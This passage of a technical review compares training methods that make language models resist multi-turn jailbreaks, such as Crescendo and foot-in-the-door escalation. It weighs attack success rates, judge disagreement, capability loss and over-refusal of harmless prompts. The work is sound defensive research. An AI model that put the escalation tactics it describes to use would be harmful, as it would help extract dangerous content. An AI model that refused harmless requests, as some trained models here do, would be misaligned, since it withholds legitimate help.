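MTSA did better than two other automated red-teaming methods, MART and HARM, which left Zephyr at 48.5% and 52.5%, respectively, against MTSA's attacker after three rounds. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss, because each method generates its own training data and the test uses the attacker from MTSA's training.

A comparison with SFT, DPO and IPO comes closer. IPO is a variant of DPO that also uses a squared loss but aims for the same log-ratio difference in every pair. All else being equal, an advantage over IPO would show that varying the target with the final scores helps, and an advantage over DPO would show the combined benefit of the graded target and the squared loss.

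*MTSA* reports the safety and helpfulness of each trained model as win rates against the original, and calls MTSA's win rate "significantly better" than the others. But its discussion gives neither numbers nor a significance test. It also doesn't specify whether the baselines trained on the same pairs, or whether they had three rounds with fresh attacks or one pass over a fixed dataset. If they had one pass, the extra rounds alone might explain the difference. Ma and colleagues later trained MTSA and DPO on the same data, which is a better test of the objective, and the results differ between their two models.

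The paper doesn't report an ASR for last-turn training either, although its central argument is that last-turn training generalizes poorly. It compares only the cost, presumably per example:

| Method | Training tokens | Regenerated tokens | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Last turn only | 1,792 | 0 | 1,792 |
| MTSA | 1,176 | 982 | 2,158 |

The total rises by 366 tokens, or 20.4%. The paper reports 16.96%, which is 366 divided by MTSA's total instead of the baseline's.

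Neither percentage reflects the total computation well, because training on a token usually takes more computation than generating one. By these counts, MTSA uses less computation if training on a token takes more than 1.6 times as much as generating one. The true break-even ratio is probably higher, because the table doesn't show whether the count includes the attacker's messages or the reward model. Still, the computation required is not a strong argument against the method, unless a developer wants the dozens of continuations per reply needed for a precise estimate at an early turn.

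### The case for rewarding only the final turn

Ma and colleagues take the opposite approach in their reinforcement learning method. The model writes every reply in a scripted attack, but only the final reply earns a reward and contributes to the gradient. They argue that the turns before the payload are innocuous and easy to handle, so if every turn were rewarded, most of the reward would come from these turns and the model would learn to defend only where it is easy to do so.

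Suppose a judge separately scores each of the five replies in an attack as 1 (good) or 0 (bad), and the reward is the average. A model that gives four harmless answers and then supplies [harmful procedure] gets 0.8, while one that refuses at the end gets 1, so the only decision that matters changes the reward by 0.2.

Ma and colleagues also tested a version that spreads the final reward over all the turns. On Llama-3.1-8B, it made the model less safe and reduced over-refusal to its lowest level. They conclude that spreading the reward pushes the model towards indiscriminate compliance.

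This is good evidence against uniform credit, which is also the weakness of trajectory-level DPO, but it doesn't test MTSA's rule. MTSA compares two replies to the same history, rather than averaging over turns or giving every reply the same share of the outcome, so a turn where both replies lead to the same ending has a target of zero. A weaker form of the objection does apply to future credit. If the developer picks turns at random, as REFUEL does, then four out of five pairs from a five-turn attack come from before the payload, where much of the difference between two endings may be luck. Those pairs add a lot of noise relative to their signal.

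The covariate shift argument is a weak objection to this kind of final-turn training because the model writes its own earlier replies during training, as in the third row of Gao and colleagues' results.

Rewarding only the final reply can still assign credit wrongly. For each script, the model generates 16 versions of the conversation with different earlier replies, and training compares their final rewards. If a careless $a_3$ makes the final request easier to grant, the penalty falls only on the final reply and $a_3$ goes uncorrected. The rule also depends on knowing which turn is the last. That is easy with a script, but a real attacker may get [harmful detail] at turn 4 and then change the subject.

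Blaming early replies matters more if early turns often contribute to the harm. He et al. estimate that about 47% of the earlier turns in successful attacks were necessary to the outcome. That is too many to dismiss, but they removed the user's message together with the model's reply, so the estimate doesn't show that a different reply would have prevented the harm. When the user asks a reasonable question, the model may have no good alternative.

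### An experiment that could decide between them

Before training, a developer could test whether the choice of an early reply affects later harm. At turn 3 of many attack dialogues, the model would write several harmless replies, and an adaptive attacker would continue from each of them a few dozen times. If the share of harmful endings is about the same whichever reply the model gave, future credit adds no useful training signal at that turn, and rewarding only the final turn loses nothing. If some replies lead to harm much less often, the developer would then check whether they are still useful answers, because rewarding replies that prevent later harm only by being unhelpful would teach the model to refuse.

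If useful differences turn up, a training comparison would be worth running. Both versions should use the same model, attack goals, loss and amount of computation, and both should train on the model's own histories. They should differ only in whether the training pairs come from the final turn or from any turn. The test would need an attacker that adapts to each trained model, a judge that counts harm at any turn, and harmless conversations that begin like attacks. The harmless conversations matter most for future credit, because any benefit from future credit must come from changing replies to questions that ordinary users also ask.

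## Attack success when the training objective changes

A fair comparison of SFT and preference training has to use the same attacks for both. Ma and colleagues used one pool of attack dialogues and benign chats, and Li and colleagues, in *TRACE*, used 400 single harmful requests. With the dialogues, SFT and DPO both made the models much safer, but which method worked better depended on the model. Neither method helped much when the training data was single requests.

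### One pool of attack dialogues

Ma and colleagues built the harmful half of their pool from AdvBench instructions, which they split into training and test sets. They assigned each training instruction at random to one of five attack methods, including Crescendo and foot-in-the-door, which starts with small requests and works up to larger ones. The benign half comes from UltraChat.

The first two of the five safety tests use the same attack methods as the training data, on held-out AdvBench instructions and on HarmBench goals. The other three are CoSafe, MHJ and MultiBreak. *MultiBreak* (2026) reports that its collection, the newer one, breaks most models more often than the older multi-turn sets do. Ma and colleagues use these three to test transfer to attack mechanisms absent from training. MHJ is only a partial test of this, because they credit two of their five training attacks to the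 paper that introduced it.

The table gives safe rates in percent. The mean counts each test equally.

| Model | Training | AdvBench | HarmBench | MultiBreak | CoSafe | MHJ | Mean |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 54.5 | 62.5 | 59.8 | 84.9 | 38.0 | 59.9 |
| | SFT | 69.4 | 79.5 | 87.0 | 88.5 | 55.1 | 75.9 |
| | DPO | 61.6 | 71.5 | 79.0 | 88.3 | 46.7 | 69.4 |
| | MTSA | 61.6 | 71.6 | 79.0 | 86.6 | 47.1 | 69.2 |
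| | MUSE-D | 61.8 | 67.5 | 74.2 | 87.4 | 45.3 | 67.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 49.2 | 52.5 | 23.8 | 82.6 | 22.3 | 46.1 |
| | SFT | 59.9 | 65.7 | 49.6 | 88.5 | 35.6 | 59.9 |
| | DPO | 80.2 | 86.6 | 83.2 | 97.5 | 53.6 | 80.2 |
| | MTSA | 79.1 | 90.2 | 85.8 | 97.8 | 70.9 | 84.8 |
| | MUSE-D | 87.6 | 90.8 | 91.0 | 97.4 | 61.5 | 85.7 |

On Llama, SFT beats DPO by about 8 points on four tests and ties on CoSafe. On Qwen, DPO wins all five tests, by margins ranging from 9 points on CoSafe to 34 on MultiBreak. The 95% confidence intervals extend less than 2 points on either side of the means, so random variation in the choice of test dialogues can't explain SFT's lead on Llama or DPO's lead on Qwen.

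SFT had a similar effect on both models, raising the mean safe rate by 16.0 points on Llama and 13.8 on Qwen. DPO raised it by 9.5 points on Llama and 34.1 on Qwen, and MTSA and MUSE-D show the same pattern. The order of the methods reverses between the two models almost entirely because preference training worked much better on Qwen.

The more elaborate preference methods were no better than plain DPO on Llama. On Qwen, MTSA beat DPO by 4.6 points and MUSE-D beat it by 5.5. MTSA's advantage comes mostly from MHJ, where it leads by 17 points, and it is never more than 4 points ahead on the other tests. The MHJ result holds under every judge Ma and colleagues tried, though this version of MTSA also refused harmless XSTest prompts most often. MUSE-D's advantage is more even, at 4 to 8 points on every test except CoSafe.

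### X-Boundary and reinforcement learning

Ma and colleagues also compared two approaches that are neither SFT nor preference optimization. *X-Boundary* (2025) introduces a method that trains on the model's internal activations. Its loss disrupts the activations for harmful content and preserves those for harmless content, including harmless prompts that the model represents much like harmful ones. In the paper's own experiments, the method produced a lower ASR than SFT and avoided the 7% loss of coding ability that SFT caused in Mistral-7B.

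In Ma and colleagues' comparison, X-Boundary reached a mean safe rate of 86.3% on Llama, well above SFT, but it scored 52.0% on MHJ, slightly below SFT. On Qwen, its mean was only 64.6%, and it scored 27.4% on MHJ, just 5 points better than no training.

Ma and colleagues developed the reinforcement learning method themselves. A system prompt instructs the model to assess the user's intent, write down a decision, and then reply. In one version, a simple rule checks whether the final decision is "refuse" for an attack or "comply" for a benign chat. In the other, the HarmBench-13B classifier judges the final reply, and the model may also choose to redirect the user safely.

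| Model | Prompt only, rule version | After training | Prompt only, classifier version | After training |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.3 | 90.4 | 60.5 | 92.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 71.8 | 93.4 | 71.1 | 87.6 |

Both versions have higher mean safe rates than every other method on both models. But the classifier version leads MUSE-D by less than 2 points on Qwen, and Ma and colleagues treat those two methods as comparable. They don't know why the better version differs between the two models.

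The system prompt accounts for some of reinforcement learning's advantage. On Qwen, the prompt alone gives a safe rate of about 71%, compared with 59.9% after SFT. Ma and colleagues don't report results for the SFT or DPO models with the same prompt, so their table compares SFT or DPO alone with reinforcement learning plus the prompt. Reinforcement learning added 24 to 32 points over the prompted model on Llama and 17 to 22 on Qwen. DPO added 34 points on Qwen, but it started from a much lower safe rate and had more room to improve.

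Reinforcement learning made the model's replies safer as well as improving its labels. When Ma and colleagues forced the trained models to write "comply" before answering the final harmful request, the replies were much safer than those of the untrained models with the same forced label. In another test, they forced a decision to refuse and then inserted the first tokens of a harmful reply. On Llama, the protection weakened gradually as they inserted more tokens, but on Qwen training helped only a little. They ran this test only on their own method. Running it on the SFT and DPO models would have shown whether lowering the probability of a harmful reply, which only DPO does directly, makes the model less likely to continue one.

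### The reversal under six judges

The judge could have caused this reversal, for example if gpt-5-mini, which judged the main results, scored one method's refusals more favourably because of their wording. Ma and colleagues therefore scored the same tests with five more judges. The table shows each judge's average across the five tests.

| Judge | Llama, SFT | Llama, DPO | Qwen, SFT | Qwen, DPO |
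|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| gpt-5-mini | 75.9 | 69.4 | 59.9 | 80.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 77.8 | 72.4 | 65.8 | 81.5 |
| StrongREJECT | 74.1 | 67.4 | 63.3 | 77.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 88.8 | 84.6 | 82.2 | 87.5 |
| Qwen3Guard | 72.2 | 68.1 | 63.8 | 77.7 |
| HarmBench-13B | 77.3 | 71.2 | 64.6 | 84.6 |

Under every judge, attack success is higher with SFT on Llama and with DPO on Qwen. This order holds in 49 of the 50 individual comparisons under the five extra judges. The size of the gap is less certain, since DPO's lead on Qwen ranges from 5 points under Llama Guard 3 to 20 under gpt-5-mini and HarmBench-13B.

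The absolute safe rates vary far more between judges. On CoSafe, the untrained Llama is safe 42.4% of the time according to StrongREJECT and 97.4% according to Llama Guard 3. *MultiBreak* also reports different attack success rates under its two judges.

When methods work very differently, even their ranking can depend on the judge. X-Boundary beats SFT on Llama by 8 to 11 points under four of the judges, but loses by 10 points under Llama Guard 3 and by 13 under Qwen3Guard. On the AdvBench attacks alone, its safe rate is 97.9% under gpt-5-mini and 36.8% under Qwen3Guard. The reason may be that disrupting a model's activations, as X-Boundary does, produces odd or incoherent replies instead of clear refusals, and that judges label those replies differently, but this is a guess.

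All five extra judges rate the untrained Llama as safer on AdvBench than the DPO-trained one, often by more than 10 points, and four rate it as safer than the SFT-trained one. A fault in the untrained model's figures is a more likely explanation than training having made the model less safe. SDGO, a reinforcement learning baseline that barely changed Llama on any other test, also scores 7 to 23 points below the untrained model on AdvBench under these judges. The comparison between SFT and DPO doesn't use the untrained model's figures.

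Ma and colleagues describe all five extra judges as held out from training, but one of them, HarmBench-13B, supplied the reward for the classifier version of their method. This overlap doesn't affect SFT or DPO.

### Tuning and other differences between the baselines

The largest problem with the comparison is tuning. Ma and colleagues started with the published settings for each method. On Llama these worked, so they kept them. On Qwen, four baselines (DPO, MTSA, MUSE-D and X-Boundary) came out no better than the untrained model, and Ma and colleagues changed the settings until they improved:

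- For DPO, they raised the learning rate to $10^{-4}$ and trained for eight epochs.
- For MTSA, they restored the original scale of the reward gap.
- For MUSE-D, they switched to a part of its data in which 89% of the chosen replies are refusals, instead of 32%.
- For X-Boundary, they added its multi-turn boundary data and rescaled the part of the loss that preserves harmless activations. Activations in Qwen3-8B are about 18 times as large as in Llama, so that part had drowned out the other.

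They mention no such change for SFT.

Without these changes to its published settings, DPO would have scored about 46% on Qwen, well below SFT's 59.9%, and SFT would have won on both models. DPO was not tested on Llama with a higher learning rate and more epochs, because the published settings already gave some improvement there. DPO's win on Qwen is good evidence that a tuned DPO can far outperform SFT on that model, but SFT's win on Llama is weaker evidence for SFT, since DPO may have been undertrained there.

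Good training metrics would not necessarily mean that a run had worked. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes a DPO run on a small Brazilian-Portuguese model. The run reached a perfect margin on its training pairs, but the model's generated replies stayed the same.

The methods also share a pool of conversations, but each builds its own training examples from it. After the change in settings, MUSE-D also used a different kind of data on Qwen than on Llama, so its 18-point higher score on Qwen can't be attributed to the model alone. Ma and colleagues don't explain how they built DPO pairs from the benign half of the pool, where the chats have no unsafe reply to reject.

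SFT and DPO may also have trained different numbers of weights. Ma and colleagues mention LoRA for DPO and MUSE-D, and use it for their own method, but don't specify whether SFT trained an adapter or the whole model. If SFT trained all of Llama's weights while DPO trained only a small adapter, the larger update could explain part of SFT's advantage on that model.

Their description of MTSA is also inconsistent. According to the main text, MTSA fits the future-reward margin "with DPO", but according to the appendix, it fits the margin to a numerical target, which is closer to the original regression loss. If the main text is right, the MTSA row tests only how MTSA builds its pairs. On Llama, MTSA and DPO score within half a point of each other on four of the five tests, so the difference in training, whatever it was, had almost no effect on those four.

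Finally, Ma and colleagues report no repeated training runs. Their confidence intervals cover the choice of test dialogues but not the variation between runs of the same method with different random seeds. A 20-point gap would probably appear again in repeated runs, but the 2-point gap between DPO and MUSE-D on Llama might not. They also have an interest in the outcome, since they are testing their own method and several of them helped create MultiBreak. This calls for caution about the reinforcement learning results, but hardly about the comparison between SFT and DPO, where they have no favourite.

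### Training on 400 single requests

Li and colleagues tested whether training on single requests protects a model in conversations. Their 400 examples are not very varied. They contain 222 distinct refusals with a median length of 14 words, and 21 of the rejected replies are empty. Neither SFT nor DPO uses any benign examples.

They trained all the weights of the three smaller models for ten passes through the data, and trained the two 27B models with LoRA for two passes. All the SFT and DPO runs used a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, a tenth of what Ma and colleagues needed for DPO on Qwen3-8B.

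The models were then tested on seven multi-turn attacks. MHJ and SafeDialBench replay fixed user messages, while ActorAttack, Crescendo, X-Teaming, STAR and RACE adapt to the model's replies. An attack counts as successful if any turn succeeds, which makes the test much harsher than Ma and colleagues' final-turn rule, particularly for X-Teaming, where most attacks involve 70 turns. GPT-4o-mini judges the responses, except on MHJ, which uses the HarmBench classifier.

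The table averages the seven attack success rates, so lower is safer. TRACE is Li and colleagues' own method.

| Model | Original | SFT | DPO | TRACE |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma-3-1B | 62.3 | 58.7 | 59.0 | 26.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.9 | 60.3 | 58.9 | 27.1 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 56.4 | 53.7 | 55.0 | 27.3 |
| Qwen-3.5-27B | unusable | 51.3 | 55.6 | 29.5 |
| Qwen-3.6-27B | 47.1 | 59.2 | 58.3 | 34.4 |

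On the three smaller models, SFT and DPO changed the mean attack success rate by less than 4 points, but some attacks became more successful. On Llama, for example, Crescendo's success rate rose from 56.0% to 62.7% after SFT and to 64.7% after DPO. Both methods made Qwen-3.6-27B more vulnerable, by 12 points for SFT and 11 for DPO.

Mean attack success across the seven attacks is lower with SFT on three models and with DPO on two. Crescendo, STAR and X-Teaming have only 150 to 159 test items each, so the difference between two seven-attack means has a margin of error of roughly 3 points. Only the 4.4-point difference on Qwen-3.5-27B exceeds that, and it favours SFT. The large DPO advantage that Ma and colleagues found on Qwen3-8B does not appear here, but Qwen3-8B is not among these models.

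### Weighting the words of a refusal

TRACE reduces attack success far more with the same 400 examples. Its main change is that some tokens of the safe reply get more weight than others. To find them, Li and colleagues compare the original model with an ablated copy, in which someone has removed the direction in the model's activations that produces refusals. For token $y_j$ of the safe reply, the contrast is

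$$r_j = \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_j \mid \text{context}) - \log \pi_{\text{abl}}(y_j \mid \text{context}).$$

A high value means that the token is much more likely when the model can refuse. Li and colleagues then give each token credit for what follows it:

$$G_j = r_j + \lambda G_{j+1}, \qquad \lambda = 0.5.$$

Suppose a reply begins "I cannot", with contrasts of 0.6 for "I", 1.0 for "cannot", and zero for every later token. Then "cannot" has $G = 1.0$, but "I" has $G = 0.6 + 0.5 \times 1.0 = 1.1$. Ranking "I" higher makes sense if the opening of a reply determines the rest. The training loss is a weighted SFT loss that generally gives more weight to tokens with an above-average $G$.

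TRACE has two other parts. One lowers the probability of selected tokens in the rejected reply and of likely alternatives to them. The other penalizes large gradients to limit damage to the model's general abilities.

Adding the weighted loss to DPO lowered the mean ASR on Llama from 58.9 to 41.3%. This doesn't show how much the weights themselves contribute, because plain DPO has no separate loss on the safe reply. A better control would add the same loss with equal weights. The closest experiment replaces the ablated copy with the original model, which makes all contrasts zero and the refusal-based weights equal. Mean ASR for the full method rises from 27.1 to 42.1% with this replacement, and to 50.4% when the weighted loss is removed. By these figures, the extra loss accounts for about 8 points and the refusal-based weights for about 15. Li and colleagues note that the replacement also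 causes a normalization problem, so the 15 points may be partly an artefact.

The choice of $\lambda$ matters a lot. Mean ASR is 43.6% with $\lambda = 0$, where each token counts only for itself, and 40.3% with $\lambda = 0.9$. Li and colleagues picked the setting on Llama using the same tests they report, which probably makes TRACE look somewhat better there than it would on new attacks. The other models also improved greatly with similar settings, so selection can't easily explain the whole effect.

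### Figures that repeat between models

*TRACE* reports the same seven multi-turn figures, to two decimal places, for the original Qwen-3.5-27B and the original Llama-3.1-8B. The two models have very different sizes and training, so this must be a copying error, and there is no usable baseline for Qwen-3.5-27B.

In the results for Qwen-3.6-27B, six of the seven figures for W-DOOR, a baseline that also weights tokens, likewise match the Llama row. Gemma-3-1B and Qwen-3.5-9B have identical results for three baselines (X-Boundary and two variants of DPO) on both MHJ and GCG, a single-turn attack.

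These repeated cells make the rest of the tables harder to trust, although none of them is an SFT or DPO result. The most doubtful claim is that every baseline made Qwen-3.6-27B more vulnerable, because most of the numbers for one of those baselines are the same as Llama's.

Li and colleagues report means over five runs, but some of the figures look odd. Crescendo and STAR have 150 goals each, so a five-run mean should be a multiple of about 0.13 points. The 49.69% and 73.65% reported for DPO on Gemma don't fit this unless some runs skipped goals. The SFT and DPO figures for Llama on these attacks do fit, but they are all multiples of about 0.67 points, which is what a single run, or five identical ones, would give. All five runs used the same training seed, so even if the means are correct, they don't measure how much results vary between seeds.

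The judge can also get individual verdicts wrong. In one example from Li and colleagues, it counts a refusal as a successful attack, even though its own explanation describes the refusal.

### How much the dialogues seem to matter

Llama-3.1-8B appears in both studies. Its starting figure is 59.9% in both, but this is a safe rate in Ma and colleagues' results and an attack success rate (ASR) in Li and colleagues'. For Ma and colleagues, training on dialogues lowered the model's mean ASR from 40.1% to 24.1% with SFT and to 30.6% with DPO. Training on single requests hardly changed the ASR with either method.

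These means come from different tests, but the MHJ results are more comparable because both studies replay its user messages to Llama-3.1-8B and include results from the HarmBench classifier. The table gives ASR in percent.

| Training | Ma and colleagues: dialogues, final turn judged | Li and colleagues: single requests, any turn judged |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 51.0 | 68.0 |
| SFT | 33.3 | 70.4 |
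| DPO | 40.4 | 62.0 |

The any-turn rule explains at least some of the difference in the first row. It doesn't obviously explain why SFT lowers ASR by 18 points in one study and raises it by 2 in the other. DPO's results differ less between the studies, with drops of 11 and 6 points. This pattern fits the idea that SFT depends heavily on having attack histories in the training data. A model trained only to refuse blunt requests has no examples of refusing after several helpful answers.

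But the two models' training differed in many ways besides the histories. Ma and colleagues' SFT model learned from its own refusals and from benign chats, whereas Li and colleagues' learned only from a few hundred stock refusals. The amount of data and the learning rate probably differed too, and any of these differences could have produced the same contrast. The attacks in Ma and colleagues' training data also overlap with those in MHJ, so their model may have learned to refuse particular tactics more than to refuse late in a conversation generally.

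TRACE is evidence that a model does not need training dialogues to resist multi-turn attacks. It used none, yet its ASR on MHJ with Llama was 22.8% under the any-turn rule, lower than SFT or DPO achieved with dialogues under the easier rule. If that figure is reliable, single requests contain enough information to protect a model in conversations, and SFT and DPO in Li and colleagues' settings did not make use of it.

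A developer could test how much of the protection comes from the attack histories by replacing each one in Ma and colleagues' training data with the plain harmful request behind it, while keeping the safe replies and the benign chats. Training the same model on the original and modified data, with SFT and again with DPO, and tuning all four runs equally would also show whether SFT depends on the histories more than DPO does.

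## Capability, over-refusal and conversation quality after training

Training a model on attack dialogues can make it lose knowledge or reasoning ability, refuse harmless requests, or give worse answers in ordinary conversation. A benchmark for one of these problems can miss the other two. Ma and colleagues measured all three in the models they trained with SFT and DPO using one pool of dialogues.

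| Model | Training | Utility | XSTest refusals | XSB refusals | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 66.3 | 10.0 | 30.0 | 6.20 |
| | SFT | 65.0 | 14.0 | 45.6 | 5.67 |
| | DPO | 66.4 | 10.4 | 34.4 | 6.26 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 65.0 | 7.2 | 15.6 | 6.08 |
| | SFT | 65.9 | 17.6 | 40.9 | 7.53 |
| | DPO | 64.2 | 26.0 | 39.4 | 5.87 |

Utility is the average score on six general benchmarks, including GSM8K, MMLU (exam questions from 57 subjects) and IFEval (instruction following). XSB is a second over-refusal test, with 340 prompts. Lower is better in both refusal columns.

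### Benchmark capability

Ma and colleagues conclude that no method meaningfully changed capability. On Llama, SFT lowered scores on five of the six benchmarks and left GSM8K unchanged. The largest drop was 3.3 points on Winogrande, a common-sense test. DPO changed none of the six scores by more than 0.6 points. On Qwen, the largest change for both methods was on IFEval, which SFT raised by 3.9 points and DPO lowered by 3.1. The averages have a margin of error of about one point.

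*MUSE* reports similar stability for plain DPO and MUSE-D.

| Model | Training | GSM8K | MMLU | GPQA | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3-8B | None | 78.14 | 67.92 | 29.46 | 7.14 |
| | DPO | 77.52 | 67.82 | 29.69 | 6.96 |
| | MUSE-D | 78.44 | 67.92 | 29.02 | 6.71 |
| Llama-3-70B | None | 92.15 | 81.40 | 37.50 | 7.98 |
| | DPO | 92.07 | 81.45 | 37.28 | 7.98 |
| | MUSE-D | 92.46 | 81.38 | 37.50 | 7.94 |
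| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 91.60 | 75.40 | 35.04 | 7.96 |
| | DPO | 89.61 | 75.36 | 34.15 | 7.99 |
| | MUSE-D | 89.61 | 75.52 | 35.94 | 7.83 |

MMLU scores stay within 0.12 points of the original model's in every row. The GPQA scores are consistent with a 448-question test, so each trained model is within four questions of its original score. The only visible loss is 2 points on GSM8K for Qwen2.5-7B, and it is the same for both methods.

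Li and colleagues also found small changes in the four models below. SFT lowered MMLU scores by 0.3 to 1.9 points, and DPO lowered them by 0.1 to 0.6. The change for TRACE ranged from a loss of 1.1 points to a gain of 1.4.

| Model | Original MMLU | SFT | DPO | TRACE |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma-3-1B | 38.70 | 36.83 | 38.52 | 40.06 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.81 | 67.52 | 67.23 | 66.71 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 78.58 | 76.69 | 78.14 | 78.44 |
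| Qwen-3.5-27B | 84.48 | 83.86 | 84.41 | 84.58 |

SFT lowered MMLU scores more than DPO did on three of these four models, and it lowered scores more on all four in HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most likely continuation of a text. SFT may therefore reduce capability slightly more than DPO, although Ma and colleagues' Qwen results suggest the opposite. Either way, the differences are too small to be a reason for choosing one method over the other.

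### Why a stable MMLU score says little about helpfulness

MMLU is a multiple-choice benchmark, usually scored by taking the answer letter to which the model gives the highest probability. With this method, the model never writes a reply, so it cannot refuse. A model that refused every chat message could keep its full MMLU score, as long as the correct letter remained the most likely of the four.

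Ma and colleagues also ran all six utility benchmarks without the chat template, the formatting that marks which text comes from the user and which from the assistant. They point out that this bypasses much of the effect of safety training, which is tied to the chat format. Omitting the template probably also explains the untrained models' low IFEval scores, 46.4% for Llama and 25.7% for Qwen.

Adding the system prompt from their reinforcement learning method changed the models' behavior even before any training. On Qwen, the classifier version of the prompt raised XSB refusals from 15.6% to 39.7%. On Llama, the rule version lowered MT-Bench from 6.20 to 5.61. Yet all six utility scores are identical to two decimal places with and without the prompt, because the benchmarks leave it out and so can't measure its effect, however large.

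Fine-tuning changes the weights, so it can affect these benchmarks in a way that a system prompt can't. But a model can become much more likely to refuse harmless requests while its capability scores stay almost the same. Li and colleagues report that on Llama-3.1-8B, TRACE lowered MMLU accuracy from 67.81 to 66.71% but raised the share of harmless XSTest prompts the model refused from 5.48 to 17.23%.

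### Refusals of harmless requests

SFT made Llama refuse ten more of the 250 XSTest prompts, and DPO made it refuse one more. Neither increase is clearly larger than the sampling error. The effect of SFT is clearer on XSB, where it raised the refusal rate by 15.6 points. DPO raised it by 4.4 points, which could still be chance.

Both methods made Qwen refuse far more often, but which one was worse depends on the test. The DPO model refused 8.4 points more than the SFT model on XSTest and 1.5 points less on XSB. The XSB result doesn't support concluding from XSTest alone that DPO caused much more over-refusal on Qwen.

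*MUSE* has no over-refusal benchmark, so the best evidence on MUSE-D comes from Ma and colleagues, who retrained it. With MUSE-D training, Llama refused 8.4% of XSTest prompts, slightly fewer than the original model, and Qwen refused 20.4%, nearly three times as many as the original. For Qwen, they switched to training data that was mostly refusals, which could explain much of the difference.

*MTSA* gives contradictory evidence on over-refusal. Its results table shows XSTest refusals falling over three rounds, from 28.3 to 23.1% on Zephyr-7B-beta and from 34.0 to 25.2% on Llama-2-7B. But the text, citing a separate figure, reports a 5.62% increase in over-refusal and describes it as a modest trade-off for the added safety. The two claims can't both describe the same measurement.

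MTSA may have really reduced over-refusal in Llama-2-7B, since it also trains on harmless prompts and rewards helpfulness, and the model initially refused so many harmless prompts that it had plenty of room to improve. But when Ma and colleagues retrained MTSA on other models, XSTest refusals rose from 7.2% to 38.4% on Qwen3-8B and from 10.0% to only 10.8% on Llama-3.1-8B, so MTSA may not reduce over-refusal in general.

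Absolute refusal rates are also hard to compare between papers, so changes within one study are more informative. Li and colleagues report that the untrained Llama-3.1-8B refuses 5.48% of XSTest prompts, while Ma and colleagues report 10.0%.

### Safety gained per extra refusal

The next table uses Ma and colleagues' results to compare the methods. It divides the increase in safe rate, averaged over their five attack tests, by the increase in refusals. The rows for refusing everything show what a perfectly safe but useless model would score.

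| Model | Training | Safe rate gained | XSTest refusals added | Ratio | XSB refusals added | Ratio |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.1-8B | SFT | 16.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 15.6 | 1.0 |
| | DPO | 9.5 | 0.4 | 24 | 4.4 | 2.2 |
| | Refuse everything | 40.1 | 90.0 | 0.45 | 70.0 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3-8B | SFT | 13.8 | 10.4 | 1.3 | 25.3 | 0.55 |
| | DPO | 34.1 | 18.8 | 1.8 | 23.8 | 1.4 |
| | Refuse everything | 53.9 | 92.8 | 0.58 | 84.4 | 0.64 |

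DPO has the better ratio in all four comparisons, but the ratios are sensitive to small changes in the number of refusals. DPO's ratio of 24 on Llama depends on a single XSTest prompt. With one more refusal it would be 12, and with one fewer it would be undefined. MUSE-D refused four fewer prompts than the untrained Llama, so its ratio is negative even though it improved on both measures.

The choice of judge matters too. Under Llama Guard 3, the average safe rate on Qwen rises by 16.1 points with SFT and 21.4 with DPO. Dividing these gains by the same XSTest increases gives 1.5 for SFT and 1.1 for DPO, which reverses their order.

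The last few points of ASR reduction can add more refusals per point than an average ratio suggests. Li and colleagues report two settings of TRACE on Llama-3.1-8B. The milder one lowers mean ASR by 28.6 points and adds 6.7 points of XSTest refusals, a ratio of 4.3. The default lowers ASR by another 4.2 points but adds another 5.1 points of refusals, a ratio of only 0.8 for the additional reduction.

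The tradeoff also depends on how many attacks and harmless requests a model actually receives. Suppose a service gets 100 harmless requests of the XSTest kind for every attack. At the rates in the table, Qwen trained with DPO would refuse about 55 more harmless requests for each additional attack it stopped. Most ordinary requests look nothing like XSTest prompts, so the share of harmless requests refused across all traffic would be lower, but a ratio above 1 clearly doesn't mean the training does more good than harm.

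The most worrying figure in the table is the 0.55 for SFT on Qwen, which is below the ratio for refusing everything. If the untrained Qwen refused a random 30% of all requests, its XSB refusals would rise to 40.9%, the same as with SFT, and its safe rate would rise to 62.3%, slightly above SFT's 59.9%. SFT is still much better than random refusal on XSTest, where random refusal would raise refusals to 35%, compared with 17.6% for SFT, and in ordinary conversation, which random refusal would ruin. But on prompts like those in XSB, the SFT model shows little ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

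Comparing methods with similar refusal rates avoids the division altogether. Several of Ma and colleagues' Qwen models refuse about 40% of XSB prompts:

| Qwen3-8B | XSB refusals | XSTest refusals | Safe rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SFT | 40.9 | 17.6 | 59.9 |
| System prompt only, classifier version | 39.7 | 10.0 | 71.1 |
| DPO | 39.4 | 26.0 | 80.2 |
| MUSE-D | 40.9 | 20.4 | 85.7 |
| Reinforcement learning, classifier version | 42.6 | 16.8 | 87.6 |

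SFT looks like a poor choice here, since the system prompt alone is safer and refuses fewer harmless prompts on both tests. DPO and MUSE-D are much safer than SFT and refuse harmless XSB prompts at nearly the same rate. SFT and DPO are not as closely matched on Llama, where DPO refuses less but is also less safe. It is unknown how often DPO would refuse if trained to be as safe as SFT.

### Quality of ordinary conversation

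On Llama, SFT lowered the MT-Bench score from 6.20 to 5.67, while DPO left it almost unchanged at 6.26. Each score has a margin of error of about 0.4, so a real decline from SFT is plausible but not certain.

SFT raised Qwen's MT-Bench score from 6.08 to 7.53, well outside the margin of error. The system prompts alone raised it to between 7.20 and 7.33, so the untrained model was probably losing points for something that either a prompt or SFT could fix. Safety training is unlikely to have made Qwen so much better at conversation.

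The spread of the scores supports this. The published intervals imply a standard deviation of about 3.3 points for the untrained model and 2.1 after SFT, which would make sense if the untrained model gave mostly good replies and some very bad ones. Qwen3-8B writes out its reasoning before it replies, and the reasoning may sometimes have left no room for an answer. Ma and colleagues don't explain the increase.

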